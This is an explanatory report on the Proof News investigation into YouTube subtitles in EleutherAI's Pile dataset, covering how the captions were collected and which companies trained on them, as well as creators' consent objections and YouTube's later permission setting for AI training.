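# The Proof News investigation of YouTube subtitles used to train AI models

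## How the subtitles were collected and how Proof News traced them

On 16 July 2024, the American nonprofit newsroom Proof News reported that Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic, Salesforce and other companies had trained AI models on the subtitles of 173,536 YouTube videos. Wired co-published the article. Annie Gilbertson, an investigative reporter at Proof News, wrote it with Alex Reisner, a writer and programmer whose earlier work for The Atlantic had traced the books in another AI dataset.

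Proof News was less than five months old at the time. Its founder, Julia Angwin, had co-founded The Markup, a newsroom that covers technology. According to Nieman Lab's *Proof News is Julia Angwin's attempt to bring the scientific method* (2024), Angwin wanted each story to carry an "ingredients label" listing its hypothesis, sample size, techniques, key findings and limitations. Several of the figures below come from the label on the YouTube story.

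A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text, which lets it write and answer questions. It learns from a large body of text called its training data. In 2020 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds models and gives them away, released a free collection of training data called the Pile. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB (about 886 GB) of text from 22 datasets, including biomedical papers, computer code, English Wikipedia, European Parliament proceedings and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. At the time, most large models learned mainly from Common Crawl, a broad archive of web pages. EleutherAI's researchers expected a mixture of smaller, better sources to help a model handle a wider range of text.

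YouTube Subtitles is one of the Pile's 22 components. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) says that EleutherAI created it for the Pile, though it took some of the other components ready-made. EleutherAI wanted captions partly because they come in many languages, while the rest of the collection is mostly English, and partly because they contain educational material, popular culture and natural dialogue.

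### Building the dataset

Sid Black, a founder of EleutherAI and a co-author of the Pile paper, collected the captions with a script. The paper describes the procedure in an appendix, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

The researchers wrote some search queries by hand and gave them to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced earlier in 2020, to generate more like them. They filtered the output by hand and repeated the process until the list was long enough. Gao and colleagues describe the terms as centred on educational topics, though not limited to them. Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* reports that there were 495 terms, based on documentation that Black left on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They included "quantum chromodynamics" and "Einstein", as well as less clearly educational terms such as "cake recipe",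 "funny vloggers", "Ben Shapiro" and "infowars". Another term was "flat earth", which probably explains why the reporters found flat-Earth videos in the data.

A program then searched YouTube for each of the 495 terms and collected up to 1,000 video IDs per term. An ID is the short code that identifies a video in its web address. Many videos appeared under more than one term, so the researchers removed the duplicates. The maximum possible was 495,000 IDs, and the finished dataset holds a little over a third of that number. Duplicates and videos without suitable captions explain some of the difference, but EleutherAI published no breakdown.

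Black fetched the captions using code that Jonas Depoix, a machine learning engineer, had written as a university student and posted on GitHub. The code requests a video's subtitles the same way a viewer's browser does when the video plays, although YouTube's terms of service prohibit access by "automated means". The script took human-made captions in every available language and skipped the ones that YouTube generates automatically.

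In the last step, the script aligned captions in different languages. It cut each version into one-minute sections by timestamp, then grouped the sections covering the same minute in random order, each labeled with its language. For a lecture with captions in English, German and Japanese, the first minute appears three times, once per language, followed by the second minute three times, and so on. Linguists call this a parallel corpus, and a model can learn from it how the languages correspond. If a video had captions in only one language, the script produced continuous text with no language label.

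The resulting dataset contains only text, with no footage, sound or still images. Proof News says so in the body of its article, although the phrase "swiped YouTube videos" in the headline might suggest otherwise. A model could learn from the captions what a presenter said and how people phrase things when they talk, but not what the presenter looks or sounds like.

### How much text there is

Gao and colleagues report that the component is 3.73 GiB, with an average document size of 22.55 KiB. That works out to roughly 173,400 documents, close to the 173,651 videos reported elsewhere in the paper, which confirms that each document corresponds to one video.

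Proof News counted 173,536 videos, which is 115 fewer. Dividing one published size by the other doesn't show which count is right, because both sizes are rounded and the result could be anywhere from about 173,200 to 173,700. The difference between the counts is less than 0.1 percent, too small to matter.

The difference in size is larger. Proof News's label lists the dataset at 5.7 GB and 489 million words, while 3.73 GiB is about 4.0 GB. Neither EleutherAI nor Proof News has explained either discrepancy. One possible explanation is that the reporters' file held more than the captions, and the way they identified the videos gives this some support (see below).

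The subtitles make up only 0.45% of the Pile's raw text. EleutherAI gave more weight to the components it considered more valuable, so one pass through the full Pile includes YouTube Subtitles twice, which raises the share to 0.60%. The share is higher still in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Gao and colleagues found 0.43 tokens per byte in the subtitles and 0.29 in the Pile as a whole, presumably because captions in scripts such as Japanese and Arabic break up into more pieces. On those figures, the subtitles make up nearly 0.9% of the tokens in a full pass, and the dataset holds about 1.7 billion tokens before any repetition. Proof News's word count works out at about 2,800 words per video, including translations.

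### From video IDs to channels

The subtitle text in the Pile doesn't include video titles or channel names, so it was hard to search for a particular YouTuber. Proof News explains on its search tool's page that its reporters took the video IDs from the dataset, submitted them to YouTube's tool for outside developers, and got back each video's title, channel and category.

It is unclear how the reporters got the IDs, since Biderman and colleagues state that EleutherAI had removed metadata from the Pile's components. The likeliest explanation is that the reporters worked from a separate copy of YouTube Subtitles that still had its IDs. That would help explain the bigger file, and it would also fit the count of videos. EleutherAI held back about 10 GiB of the Pile from the training portion, so a count of that portion alone should have come up more than a thousand videos short, not 115. This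 explanation is an inference, and Proof News has not published the details that would confirm it.

The lookup produced a list of more than 48,000 channels, or between three and four videos per channel on average. The average hides a very uneven spread. Proof News named institutions such as Khan Academy, MIT and Harvard, news organisations including the BBC, NPR and The Wall Street Journal, and the late-night programmes of Stephen Colbert, John Oliver and Jimmy Kimmel. For some individual channels it gave figures:

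| Channel | Subscribers, July 2024 | Videos in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Crash Course | nearly 16 million | 871 |
| Jacksepticeye | nearly 31 million | 377 |
| PewDiePie | 111 million | 337 |
| SciShow | 8 million | 228 |
| The David Pakman Show | more than 2 million | nearly 160 |
| Einstein Parrot | nearly 150,000 | 146 |
| Professor Dave Explains | 3 million | 140 |
| Marques Brownlee | 19 million | 7 |
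| MrBeast | 289 million | 2 |

A channel's popularity does not predict how many of its videos are in the dataset. MrBeast had more than twice as many subscribers as PewDiePie but contributed two videos to PewDiePie's 337. How Black built the dataset probably explains much of this. A video could enter only if one of the 495 searches returned it and somebody had written captions for it. Crash Course and SciShow make captioned educational videos, which fit the search terms closely. PewDiePie and Jacksepticeye don't make educational videos, but a search for "funny vloggers" could have returned theirs, and a channel with thousands of uploads has more chances to be included than one with a few hundred. Einstein Parrot, a channel about a talking African grey, may be in the table because "Einstein" was one of the search terms. These explanations are inferences, since neither EleutherAI nor Proof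 News has matched videos to the searches that found them.

More than 12,000 of the videos, about 7%, were no longer on YouTube when Proof News investigated, but their captions remained in the dataset. In at least one case, the creator had deleted their whole online presence. YouTube's developer tool does not normally return a title or channel for a deleted video, so the counts for creators who have taken videos down may well be too low. Proof News does not explain how it handled these videos.

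### The search tool and its limits

Alongside the article, Proof News published a page, under Reisner's byline, where anyone could type in the name of a channel or video to see whether it was in the dataset. The dataset was public, but it required technical skill and a lot of disk space, so most of the people whose words it contained could not use it. Gilbertson tried the tool just before an interview with the American radio programme Marketplace and found one of the programme's videos in the dataset.

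A positive result from the search tool is more informative than a negative one. Proof News warns that the tool will "occasionally return false negatives" for channels and videos that are in the data, and asks users to check their spelling. It does not estimate how often false negatives occur. The newsroom relaunched in 2026, and the page was still online late that year with its search prompt and warning, but there is no confirmation that the search still returns results.

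The list of videos is close to complete, but Proof News stated on its ingredients label that it could not identify every company that had used the subtitles, because AI companies seldom disclose their training data.

### What was new

EleutherAI had been open about the dataset. The Pile paper gave its name, size, number of videos and method of collection, and EleutherAI published the code. Biderman and colleagues described the dataset again in January 2022. The software developer Simon Willison therefore called the story "nothing new" in a blog post that reused the article's title, *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*. He noted that the Pile was four years old and that developers had used it widely, but he found the response from creators more notable.

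In an interview for Marketplace's *For data-hungry tech companies, YouTube is a gold mine* (2024), Gilbertson said the reporters knew people had used the dataset to train AI, but that "nobody had cracked it open" and reported on the contents. This description seems fair, since the paper gave the number of videos, 173,651, but did not name any of them. None of the creators Proof News interviewed had known that their work was included, although the dataset had been disclosed in the technical literature three and a half years earlier. Proof News named the videos, provided a way to look them up, and listed companies that had reported using the Pile.

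Reisner had used the same method a year earlier on Books3, another component of the Pile and, at 101 GiB, a far bigger one. *Revealed* (Reisner, 2023), an article for The Atlantic, describes the steps. The Pile was too large to open in a text editor, so Reisner wrote a program to extract every line labelled "Books3". Each line held the complete text of a book, with no title or author attached. A second program searched the text for ISBNs, the numbers that publishers assign to editions, and a third looked those up in an online book database. This identified more than 170,000 of the roughly 190,000 entries. The rest had no ISBN or did not appear in the database. A follow-up article that September, excerpted in beSpacific's *These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech*, included a search tool for the 183,000 titles for which Reisner had an author's name by then.

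In both cases the developers had reduced the works to anonymous text, but an identifier left in the data made it possible to identify them. Video IDs are the better identifier because YouTube assigns exactly one to every video, while a book may have several ISBNs or none. Reisner also noted that reissues could inflate the count of books.

Reisner has since applied the technique on a much larger scale at The Atlantic, as a staff writer and founder of its AI Watchdog project. In September 2025 the magazine published a search tool for YouTube videos in more than a dozen datasets. The datasets contain the videos themselves, and developers have used them mainly for systems that generate or analyse video. No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI* reports that they contain over 15.8 million videos from more than two million channels, about ninety times as many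 videos as YouTube Subtitles. Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025) reports that Reisner again extracted unique identifiers and looked them up on YouTube, finding at least 33,000 videos from the BBC and nearly 50,000 from TED. The political commentator David Pakman had nearly 160 videos in the 2020 dataset and over 15,000 in the newer ones, according to Nieman Lab (2025).

The Atlantic warns users of its tool that a video's presence in a dataset does not mean that a company trained on it, because developers can leave items out. The warning is reproduced in beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI*. When the project added music in June 2026, Electronic Groove's *The Atlantic expands AI Watchdog with music dataset search tool* noted that a recording missing from the database might still have been used as training data elsewhere.

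Proof News put no such caution on its 2024 tool, whose page says that companies used the subtitles "according to their own research papers and posts". But here too, the presence of subtitles in a dataset does not prove that a company used them. Biderman and colleagues list several models trained on only selected parts of the Pile, so a company could have used the Pile without training on the YouTube component.

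## What shows that each company used the subtitles, and how the companies answered

Gilbertson told Marketplace that Proof News reporters searched research papers and GitHub posts for mentions of either the Pile or YouTube Subtitles. They did not inspect any company's training data. The company documents that the article describes are about the Pile, so the companies' use of the subtitles is inferred from their reports that they trained models on the Pile, which contains the subtitles.

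EleutherAI shuffled the documents from all 22 components of the Pile together, so any company that trained on the whole collection as distributed also trained on the subtitles. Developers who wanted to leave out a component had to filter it out, which was easy because each document is labeled with its source (Reisner used these labels to extract Books3). Some developers did this, and the models that Biderman and colleagues list as trained on "custom subsets" of the Pile were trained on its subtitles only if their developers chose to include the YouTube Subtitles component.

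The evidence therefore depends largely on how each company described its data. It is much stronger for some of the six companies Proof News named than for others.

### Bloomberg, Salesforce and Apple

The best evidence concerns Bloomberg, which the article mentions only in passing. BloombergGPT is a language model for financial work with 50 billion parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) lists "YouTubeSubtitles" as a component of the model's training data, with about 170,000 documents and 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.19% of the total. Because Bloomberg's own researchers name the component, its use doesn't have to be inferred from the use of the Pile.

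Bloomberg's other figures are consistent with what EleutherAI published. Dividing the 3.3 billion characters of subtitles by the average document length gives about 166,000 documents, several thousand fewer than EleutherAI collected. Some shortfall is expected because EleutherAI held back part of the Pile and Bloomberg removed duplicates. The subtitles average 2.54 characters per token, compared with 4.89 for the whole training set, which suggests that Bloomberg kept the non-English subtitles even though it was building a model for English financial text.

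Bloomberg assembled 709 billion tokens and trained BloombergGPT on 569 billion of them. If it mixed its sources evenly, about a billion of the tokens it trained on were subtitles. Wu and colleagues say they chose the Pile because other developers had already trained models on it successfully, EleutherAI had cleaned it, and it covered many subjects. They single out its court opinions and computer code as useful to Bloomberg's teams, and seem to have included the subtitles only because they were part of the Pile.

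Salesforce's paper, *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022), doesn't name the subtitles, but it strongly suggests that the company used them. It describes a family of models that write computer programs, all trained first on the Pile. The paper describes the Pile as 825.18 GiB of text from 22 subsets, which matches the complete collection. Salesforce then trained copies of these models on code in six programming languages, and copies of those on Python alone, so even the Python models began with the Pile.

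Proof News does not name the Salesforce model, but it quotes the CodeGen paper, and one quotation is misleading. The article says that Salesforce's developers found profanity and bias in the Pile and warned that these could lead to "vulnerabilities and safety concerns". In the paper, that phrase refers to flaws in the programs that CodeGen writes, a risk the paper lists separately from offensive language. The mistake has no bearing on whether Salesforce used the subtitles.

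Apple's OpenELM is a family of four small language models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. The paper *OpenELM* (Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues, 2024) lists four public sources of training data, totalling about 1.8 trillion tokens. One is a "deduplicated PILE" of 207 billion tokens, nearly 12% of the total. The researchers used "a subset" of two of the other sources, RedPajama and Dolma, and they itemise the parts they used. They don't describe the Pile as a subset or break it down, so Apple probably used all 22 components, minus duplicated text.

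Apple also filtered out passages under 200 characters or 256 tokens. This would have removed few of the subtitles, since documents in that component average more than 20,000 characters' worth of data.

### Nvidia, Databricks and Anthropic

Nvidia has trained more than one model on material from the Pile, and whether the training data included YouTube Subtitles depends on the model. Megatron-Turing, which Nvidia built with Microsoft in 2021, used selected components of the Pile. Biderman and colleagues list it under eleven of the 22, including Books3, GitHub and PubMed Abstracts, but not under YouTube Subtitles. Megatron-Turing alone would therefore be weak evidence that Nvidia used the subtitles.

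Nvidia built a different model, NeMo Megatron-GPT 20B. Its model card, the documentation page published with the model, is NVIDIA's *NeMo Megatron-GPT 20B*, which lists the training data as "The Piles" dataset from EleutherAI and mentions no exclusions. The card for a smaller version, NVIDIA's *nemo megatron gpt 1.3B*, repeats the sentence with the same misspelling. Nvidia uploaded the larger model in September 2022, according to the file history of NVIDIA's *nemo-megatron-gpt-20B* (2022). Nvidia therefore probably used the subtitles, but the evidence is weaker than Salesforce's paper because it is a single sentence with no size, token count or list of components.

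Proof News reports that Databricks trained models on the Pile but does not say which ones. The most likely candidate is Dolly 2.0, an instruction-following model that Databricks released in 2023. Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* shows that the company built it by further training EleutherAI's Pythia-12b on about 15,000 instructions and answers that Databricks employees had written. EleutherAI, not Databricks, had trained the Pythia models on the Pile, as the *Pythia-12B-deduped* card confirms.

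If Dolly is the model in question, "trained on the Pile" only loosely describes what Databricks did. Databricks started with a Pythia model that had already been trained on the subtitles, and licensed the result for commercial use. Most of Dolly's ability seems to come from that earlier training. On seven standard tests, Databricks reports an average score of 0.568 for Dolly and 0.560 for the Pythia model.

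The main evidence on Anthropic comes from its spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, who confirmed to Proof News that the company had used the Pile for Claude, its AI assistant. She added, "The Pile includes a very small subset of YouTube subtitles." She did not say in that sentence whether Anthropic had kept the subset, but a company that had removed it would have had good reason to tell a reporter who was asking about the subtitles.

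Some evidence suggests that Anthropic may have left out the YouTube subtitles, because it had used only selected parts of the Pile before. Biderman and colleagues list a 2021 Anthropic paper under eight components, including court opinions, patents and the film and television subtitles of OpenSubtitles, but not under YouTube Subtitles. Anthropic's own account of the data for those models does not mention YouTube either. More than half of the text came from Common Crawl, about a third from books, and the rest from smaller sources, most of them taken from the Pile, such as legal documents, patents, chat logs and film scripts.

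Neither list is reliable enough to rule out the subtitles. Anthropic introduced its smaller sources with the word "including", so there may have been others. EleutherAI's datasheet doesn't list Anthropic under Wikipedia or Stack Exchange, though Anthropic named both. The 2021 models were also research systems that came before Claude, which Martinez was talking about. Anthropic probably trained Claude on the subtitles, but it has published no document that confirms this the way Bloomberg's table does for Bloomberg.

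### The subtitles' share of OpenELM

Apple gives a token count for the Pile but none for the components, so the amount of subtitle text in OpenELM has to be estimated from EleutherAI's figures. The subtitles are 0.45% of the Pile by size. Adjusting for the tokens per byte that Gao and colleagues measured in the subtitles and in the Pile as a whole gives their share of its tokens:

0.45% × (0.4349 ÷ 0.29335) ≈ 0.67%

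The subtitles would account for about 0.9 billion of Apple's 207 billion tokens at a share of 0.45%, or about 1.4 billion at 0.67%. That is between 0.05% and 0.08% of the 1.8 trillion tokens in OpenELM's data. The calculation uses raw sizes because EleutherAI included the subtitles twice, and deduplication should remove the second copy.

The estimate assumes that deduplication removed the same fraction of the subtitles as of everything else. The Pile holds roughly 260 billion tokens before any repetition, so Apple's version is about a fifth smaller, and much of the removed text may have been repeated web text. If deduplication removed no subtitles, about 1.7 billion tokens of them would remain, which is still just under 0.1% of OpenELM's data. The estimate also assumes that Apple's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides captions much as EleutherAI's did. Apple used the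 tokeniser from Meta's Llama models, which may divide Japanese or Arabic differently.

Bloomberg's numbers provide a check, since Bloomberg also removed duplicates and built its own tokeniser. Wu and colleagues counted 1.3 billion tokens of subtitles among 184 billion from the Pile, or 0.7%. At the same proportion, Apple would have nearly 1.5 billion. OpenELM's training data therefore probably contains between 1 and 1.5 billion tokens of subtitles. Mehta and colleagues may have trained the models on slightly fewer, because they used only about 1.5 trillion of the 1.8 trillion tokens in the full dataset.

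A typical video supplied about 8,000 of OpenELM's training tokens, or one in every 220 million. OpenELM would almost certainly have been about as capable without any one channel's subtitles, and probably without the whole set of YouTube subtitles.

The value of the subtitles as a type of text is harder to establish. Jai Vipra, an AI policy researcher at Fundação Getulio Vargas Law School in Rio de Janeiro, told Proof News that transcribed speech is potentially a "gold mine" because it can help models to imitate how people talk. Books and web pages contain less of this speech, so captions could matter more than their volume suggests. Gao and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect. They found that models trained on the Pile predicted text from every component, including the subtitles, better than models trained on Common Crawl did. But that result reflects the effect of the whole collection,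 and a model that predicts captions better may not be better at anything else. A proper test would compare two models that were identical except that one was trained without the subtitles. Mehta and colleagues report no such test for OpenELM.

### The replies

| Company | Model | Main evidence | Are the subtitles named? | Reply to the July 2024 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | BloombergGPT | Wu and colleagues | Yes, with a token count | None |
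| Salesforce | CodeGen | Nijkamp and colleagues | No, but the complete Pile is described | Confirmed using the Pile |
| Apple | OpenELM | Mehta and colleagues | No | None at first; a statement two days later |
| Nvidia | NeMo Megatron-GPT | Model card | No | Declined to comment |
| Databricks | Dolly 2.0 (probably) | Model card | No | None |
| Anthropic | Claude | Spokesperson's statement | Yes, as part of the Pile | Confirmed using the Pile |

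Only Salesforce and Anthropic gave Proof News a substantive answer before publication, and both denied wrongdoing. Neither disputed that the Pile contained the subtitles.

Caiming Xiong, Salesforce's vice president of AI research and a co-author of the CodeGen paper, said that the company had used the Pile for "academic and research purposes" and stressed that the dataset was "publicly available". His answer explains how Salesforce got the text but not whether the people who wrote the captions had agreed to this use, which was the creators' complaint. Proof News pointed out that Salesforce later released the model to the public and that users had downloaded it at least 86,000 times. The release can still fit Xiong's description of research use, because the CodeGen paper presented it as part of the research, intended to give other scientists a model they could study.

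Anthropic's Martinez argued that YouTube's terms cover direct use of the platform, which is "distinct from use of The Pile dataset". This legal position is convenient for any company that trains on data somebody else has collected. Martinez referred questions about possible violations to the Pile's creators at EleutherAI, which did not respond to Proof News's questions.

Google, which owns YouTube, was not among the companies accused of using the dataset. Its spokesperson Jack Malon told Proof News that the company had taken "action over the years to prevent abusive, unauthorized scraping", but did not answer questions about other companies' use of the material.

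Nvidia refused to comment, so the main evidence that it used the subtitles is its model cards. A group of YouTubers sued the company in November 2025, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025), that case concerns video for its Cosmos model, not the Pile.

Apple later told a different publication, 9to5Mac, that OpenELM doesn't power any of its AI features, including Apple Intelligence, the set of AI tools it had announced for iPhones and Macs a month earlier. Apple said it had created OpenELM only for research and had no plans for new versions. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Not Trained on YouTube Content, Says Apple* dates the statement to Thursday, 18 July. Neither account includes a denial that Apple trained OpenELM on the subtitles.

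Both outlets drew a broader conclusion than Apple's statement supports. 9to5Mac reasoned that because OpenELM is not part of Apple Intelligence, the subtitles are not either, and the MacRumors headline attributes a similar claim to Apple. But a company can train two models on the same dataset. To rule that out, Apple would have had to say that it did not use the Pile, or any other copy of the subtitles, for the models in its products.

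Apple had said that it trained those models on licensed data and on public data collected by its web crawler. A later technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), adds data "curated from publicly available or open-sourced datasets", but does not name the datasets. The Pile would fit that description, but so would many other collections, and there is no positive evidence that Apple used the Pile for anything except OpenELM. The report also says that Apple lets web publishers opt out of its crawler, but this would not help a YouTuber whose captions reached Apple in a dataset that someone else had compiled.

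## What creators objected to and what consent would require

None of the creators Proof News interviewed had agreed to the use of their captions, but their objections differed. Some mainly wanted AI companies to ask first. Others wanted payment, or feared that the companies' products would compete with them. Their views may not be typical of the owners of the more than 48,000 channels in the dataset, because Proof News tried to reach the owners of the channels it named and many did not reply.

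### The complaints

The political commentator David Pakman told Proof News that nobody had asked his permission to use his videos. Julie Walsh Smith, chief executive of Complexly, which produces Crash Course and SciShow, said the company was "frustrated" to learn that others had used its educational videos "without our consent".

Gilbertson told Marketplace that some of the YouTubers she interviewed didn't mind sharing their data, but thought companies should tell them, give them a choice and maybe pay them. Some already used AI tools for research or organisation. One YouTuber, who makes a history show, was not surprised and called the practice "capitalism up to its old tricks".

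Pakman also argued that if AI companies are paid, he should be too. Four people work full time on his show. He pointed out that some media companies had recently signed agreements to license their work for AI training.

The amount would depend heavily on how it was calculated. Going by the average for the dataset, Pakman's videos supplied less than a millionth of the tokens in OpenELM's training data. If Apple had set aside $1 million for everyone whose text it used and divided the money by tokens, he would have received about 70 cents. Paying for the work that went into the text would cost far more. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that paying the people who wrote training data would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages.

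In a post on X quoted in Benzinga's *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Accused Of Using YouTube Videos To Train AI Models*, technology reviewer Marques Brownlee said that he pays a service by the minute for accurate transcriptions and uploads them to YouTube. Companies that scrape transcripts, he wrote, "are stealing paid work in more than one way". He also said in a one-minute YouTube video that he pays for subtitles on each of his videos, according to TweakTown's *MKBHD responds to Apple using his YouTube videos to train its AI*.

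EleutherAI's script took only human-made captions, so a channel that relied entirely on YouTube's automatic captions would have stayed out of the dataset, while one that paid for better captions could end up in it. Brownlee did not say when he began paying for captions, so he may not have paid for those on his seven videos in the 2020 dataset.

He was more lenient towards Apple, writing in another post that it "technically avoids 'fault'" because it did not do the scraping. Benzinga dates that post to 16 July, the day the investigation appeared.

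Dave Farina, who hosts Professor Dave Explains, said that if companies profit from his work by building a product that puts him out of work, there should be a conversation about compensation or regulation. Dave Wiskus, chief executive of Nebula, a streaming service that creators partly own, called the use of the videos "theft" and warned that studios may use generative AI to replace as many artists as they can.

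Most of the models that Proof News wrote about are poor examples of the threat to YouTubers. CodeGen writes computer programs, BloombergGPT handles financial text, and no model could learn from captions alone how to make videos. Claude could help someone write scripts for a rival channel, but systems that generate video are probably a greater danger, and developers train those on other datasets.

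Pakman had already come across a different kind of copying, a TikTok clip in which a clone of the broadcaster Tucker Carlson's voice read one of Pakman's scripts word for word. Only one commenter seemed to notice that it was fake. Someone could have made the clip with the script and voice-cloning software, without a model trained on YouTube Subtitles.

Abigail Thorn, an actor who makes the channel Philosophy Tube, described the most distress. In a post on X that Willison quotes, she wrote that EleutherAI had stolen many of her videos and that Apple, Nvidia and other companies had bought the data. She said she "lay on the floor and cried" when she found out.

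Willison called the part about a sale "a slight misrepresentation", because EleutherAI had given the Pile away since 2020. He was right, but Thorn's main complaint, in a recording that Marketplace played, was about companies using her writing to attract investors and paying customers. They could do that whether or not EleutherAI charged them for the data.

Willison also thought that attitudes had changed. Four years earlier, he wrote, academic researchers sharing 170,000 YouTube subtitles would probably have attracted no attention. Some evidence supports this. Kandpal and colleagues note that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023, as people learned how companies were using web data. But the lack of protest in 2020 does not show that creators accepted the practice, since the ones Proof News interviewed did not know about it.

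Proof News itself raised the problem of withdrawal, noting that the dataset still contained captions from deleted videos. One creator had deleted their entire online presence, but the article does not quote them or explain why the other videos disappeared. Marcia, who looks after the parrot on the Einstein Parrot channel, at first found it funny that AI models had learned from a bird that mimics her, but then worried that someone could make a digital copy of him and have it curse.

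### Consent in the Pile paper

EleutherAI had thought about consent before it released the Pile. Gao and colleagues wrote that developers typically have no legal duty to get an author's permission before training on a text, but that many people see asking as a moral obligation. They set out three tiers:

- **Public:** anyone can readily get the data on the internet for free.
- **Compliant with terms of service:** the collection and use follow the rules of the website that hosts the data.
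- **Authorial consent:** the authors agreed to the use, or could not reasonably have assumed that nobody would use their work for purposes such as research.

The researchers treated unclear consent as no consent, and published a table showing which of the three tiers each of the 22 components met. About a dozen met all three, while YouTube Subtitles met only the first.

| Component | Public | Compliant with terms of service | Authorial consent |
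|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub | Yes | Yes | No |
| YouTube Subtitles | Yes | No | No |

Any company that read the paper could therefore see that the creators had not agreed and that the collection broke YouTube's rules.

Companies still tend to rely on the first tier. Salesforce stressed that the Pile was publicly available, and Apple has made a similar argument in a separate lawsuit over YouTube videos, according to the OECD's *Apple Sued for Using YouTube Videos to Train AI Models Without Permission* (2026).

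Gao and colleagues point out that even following a site's rules is not the same as having an author's consent, because people rarely read terms of service. They also cite the criticism that platforms often shut out independent researchers while requiring users to accept the platform's own use of their data. This is a reasonable criticism of YouTube, whose owner also trains on its videos. But the creators did not write YouTube's rules, and ignoring those rules did not get the creators' consent. The argument is also stronger for a nonprofit research group than for Apple or Nvidia.

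Gao and colleagues identify five components of the Pile, including YouTube Subtitles, that failed both of the stricter tests. They argue that using these components did not add significantly to the harm already done by "the widespread publication of these datasets". They also argue that their processing, and the difficulty of identifying particular files in the Pile, limited the harm.

The argument that a dataset had already been published fails for YouTube Subtitles, because EleutherAI created it. The paper acknowledges this and says instead that the code for fetching captions was popular and easy to obtain. By July 2024 more than 2,000 GitHub users had bookmarked or endorsed the code, and its author, Jonas Depoix, had remarked that YouTube could have blocked it but had not. This shows that other people could have built such a dataset, but not that anyone had. The captions were already public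 on YouTube, where creators could take them down, but deleting a video had no effect on EleutherAI's copy of its captions.

The argument about identification held up longer. Nearly four years passed before Proof News matched the captions to their videos and channels, and its reporters probably needed a copy of the dataset that still had the video IDs. The captions in the Pile itself may be as hard to trace in bulk as the researchers thought. But anonymity does little to address lost income or competition, and it made it harder for creators to discover that their work was in the dataset and to object to its use.

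A better defence would be that each creator was harmed only slightly, since no single channel's captions are likely to have made a noticeable difference to a model. Farina answered that kind of argument by saying "it's still the sheer principle of it".

### Removing the captions from a trained model

Proof News states that "once ingested by AI, data cannot be unlearned". This is too strong, because a company can train a new model from scratch without the captions. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes retraining as the gold standard, but says it takes too much computing power to be practical for modern language models. Researchers have therefore developed methods that alter an existing model, which need less computing power but are less reliable. One team tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, but later analysis found that traces remained.

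So the claim is close to true in practice for a large model. Apple could more easily retrain a small model like OpenELM, but it could not recall the copies that other people had downloaded. The Pile is hard to withdraw for the same reason. By July 2024 it was no longer available on its official download site, but people could still get it through file-sharing services.

### YouTube's permission setting

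Because removal is difficult, creators have much more control if they can refuse before training starts. In December 2024, YouTube introduced a setting that lets creators allow other companies to train on their videos. It is off by default, so creators don't have to do anything to refuse.

A creator who turns the setting on can choose individual companies or allow all of them. The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* lists 17 companies available at launch, including Apple, Anthropic and Nvidia but not Salesforce, Databricks or Bloomberg. According to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*, choosing "all" also allows companies not on the list.

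The permission covers every eligible video on the channel, and anyone else who holds rights in a video must also agree. YouTube publishes each video's status through its tool for outside developers, the same tool Proof News used to look up titles and channels. A company can use a video's ID to check its status before training on it, which EleutherAI could not do in 2020. YouTube may also share the videos with the companies that a creator has allowed.

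The setting gives creators the choice Pakman and Complexly said they never had. It doesn't provide the payment Pakman wanted, because YouTube doesn't arrange payment between companies and creators. Creators can change the setting at any time, and YouTube updates the published status within seven days. But YouTube warns that it can't control what an outside company does, and changing the setting doesn't remove anything from a model already trained on the videos.

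The setting also does little to stop a company that doesn't ask permission. YouTube's terms already prohibited scraping when Black collected the captions, and the setting records permissions but doesn't make scraping technically harder.

### Training by Google and OpenAI

The setting applies only to outside companies. Peters (2024) noted in *YouTube is letting creators opt in to allowing third-party AI training* that when the setting launched, creators still could not stop Google from training on their videos. The New York Times had reported earlier in 2024 that Google used text from YouTube videos to train its models. A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that the company's agreements with creators permitted this.

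If that is right, Google's use meets the first two of the Pile paper's tiers but not necessarily the third. A creator who accepts YouTube's terms to publish a video has not clearly chosen to help train Google's AI, and Gao and colleagues adopted a strict standard under which unclear consent does not count.

In June 2026, Google announced a way for website publishers to opt out of its AI search features, as British regulators ordered it to let publishers restrict the use of their content, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that the European Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with answers due by 28 August. The opt-out concerns web publishers and search, so it doesn't settle the complaint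 about training on YouTube videos.

OpenAI has no comparable agreement with creators. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, according to Quartz. Days earlier, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had said that training on the site's videos or transcripts would be a "clear violation" of its policies. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the report. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a Wall Street Journal reporter that she was "not sure" whether the company had used YouTube videos for its video generator, Sora.

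If the report is accurate, OpenAI's use fails the same two tests as YouTube Subtitles, on a much larger scale. At 150 spoken words a minute, the 489 million words in YouTube Subtitles, including translations, amount to about 54,000 hours of speech. A million hours would be more than 18 times as much. OpenAI was among the companies that creators could authorise when YouTube launched its setting, so it now has a way to get permission for future training.

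### Openly licensed videos

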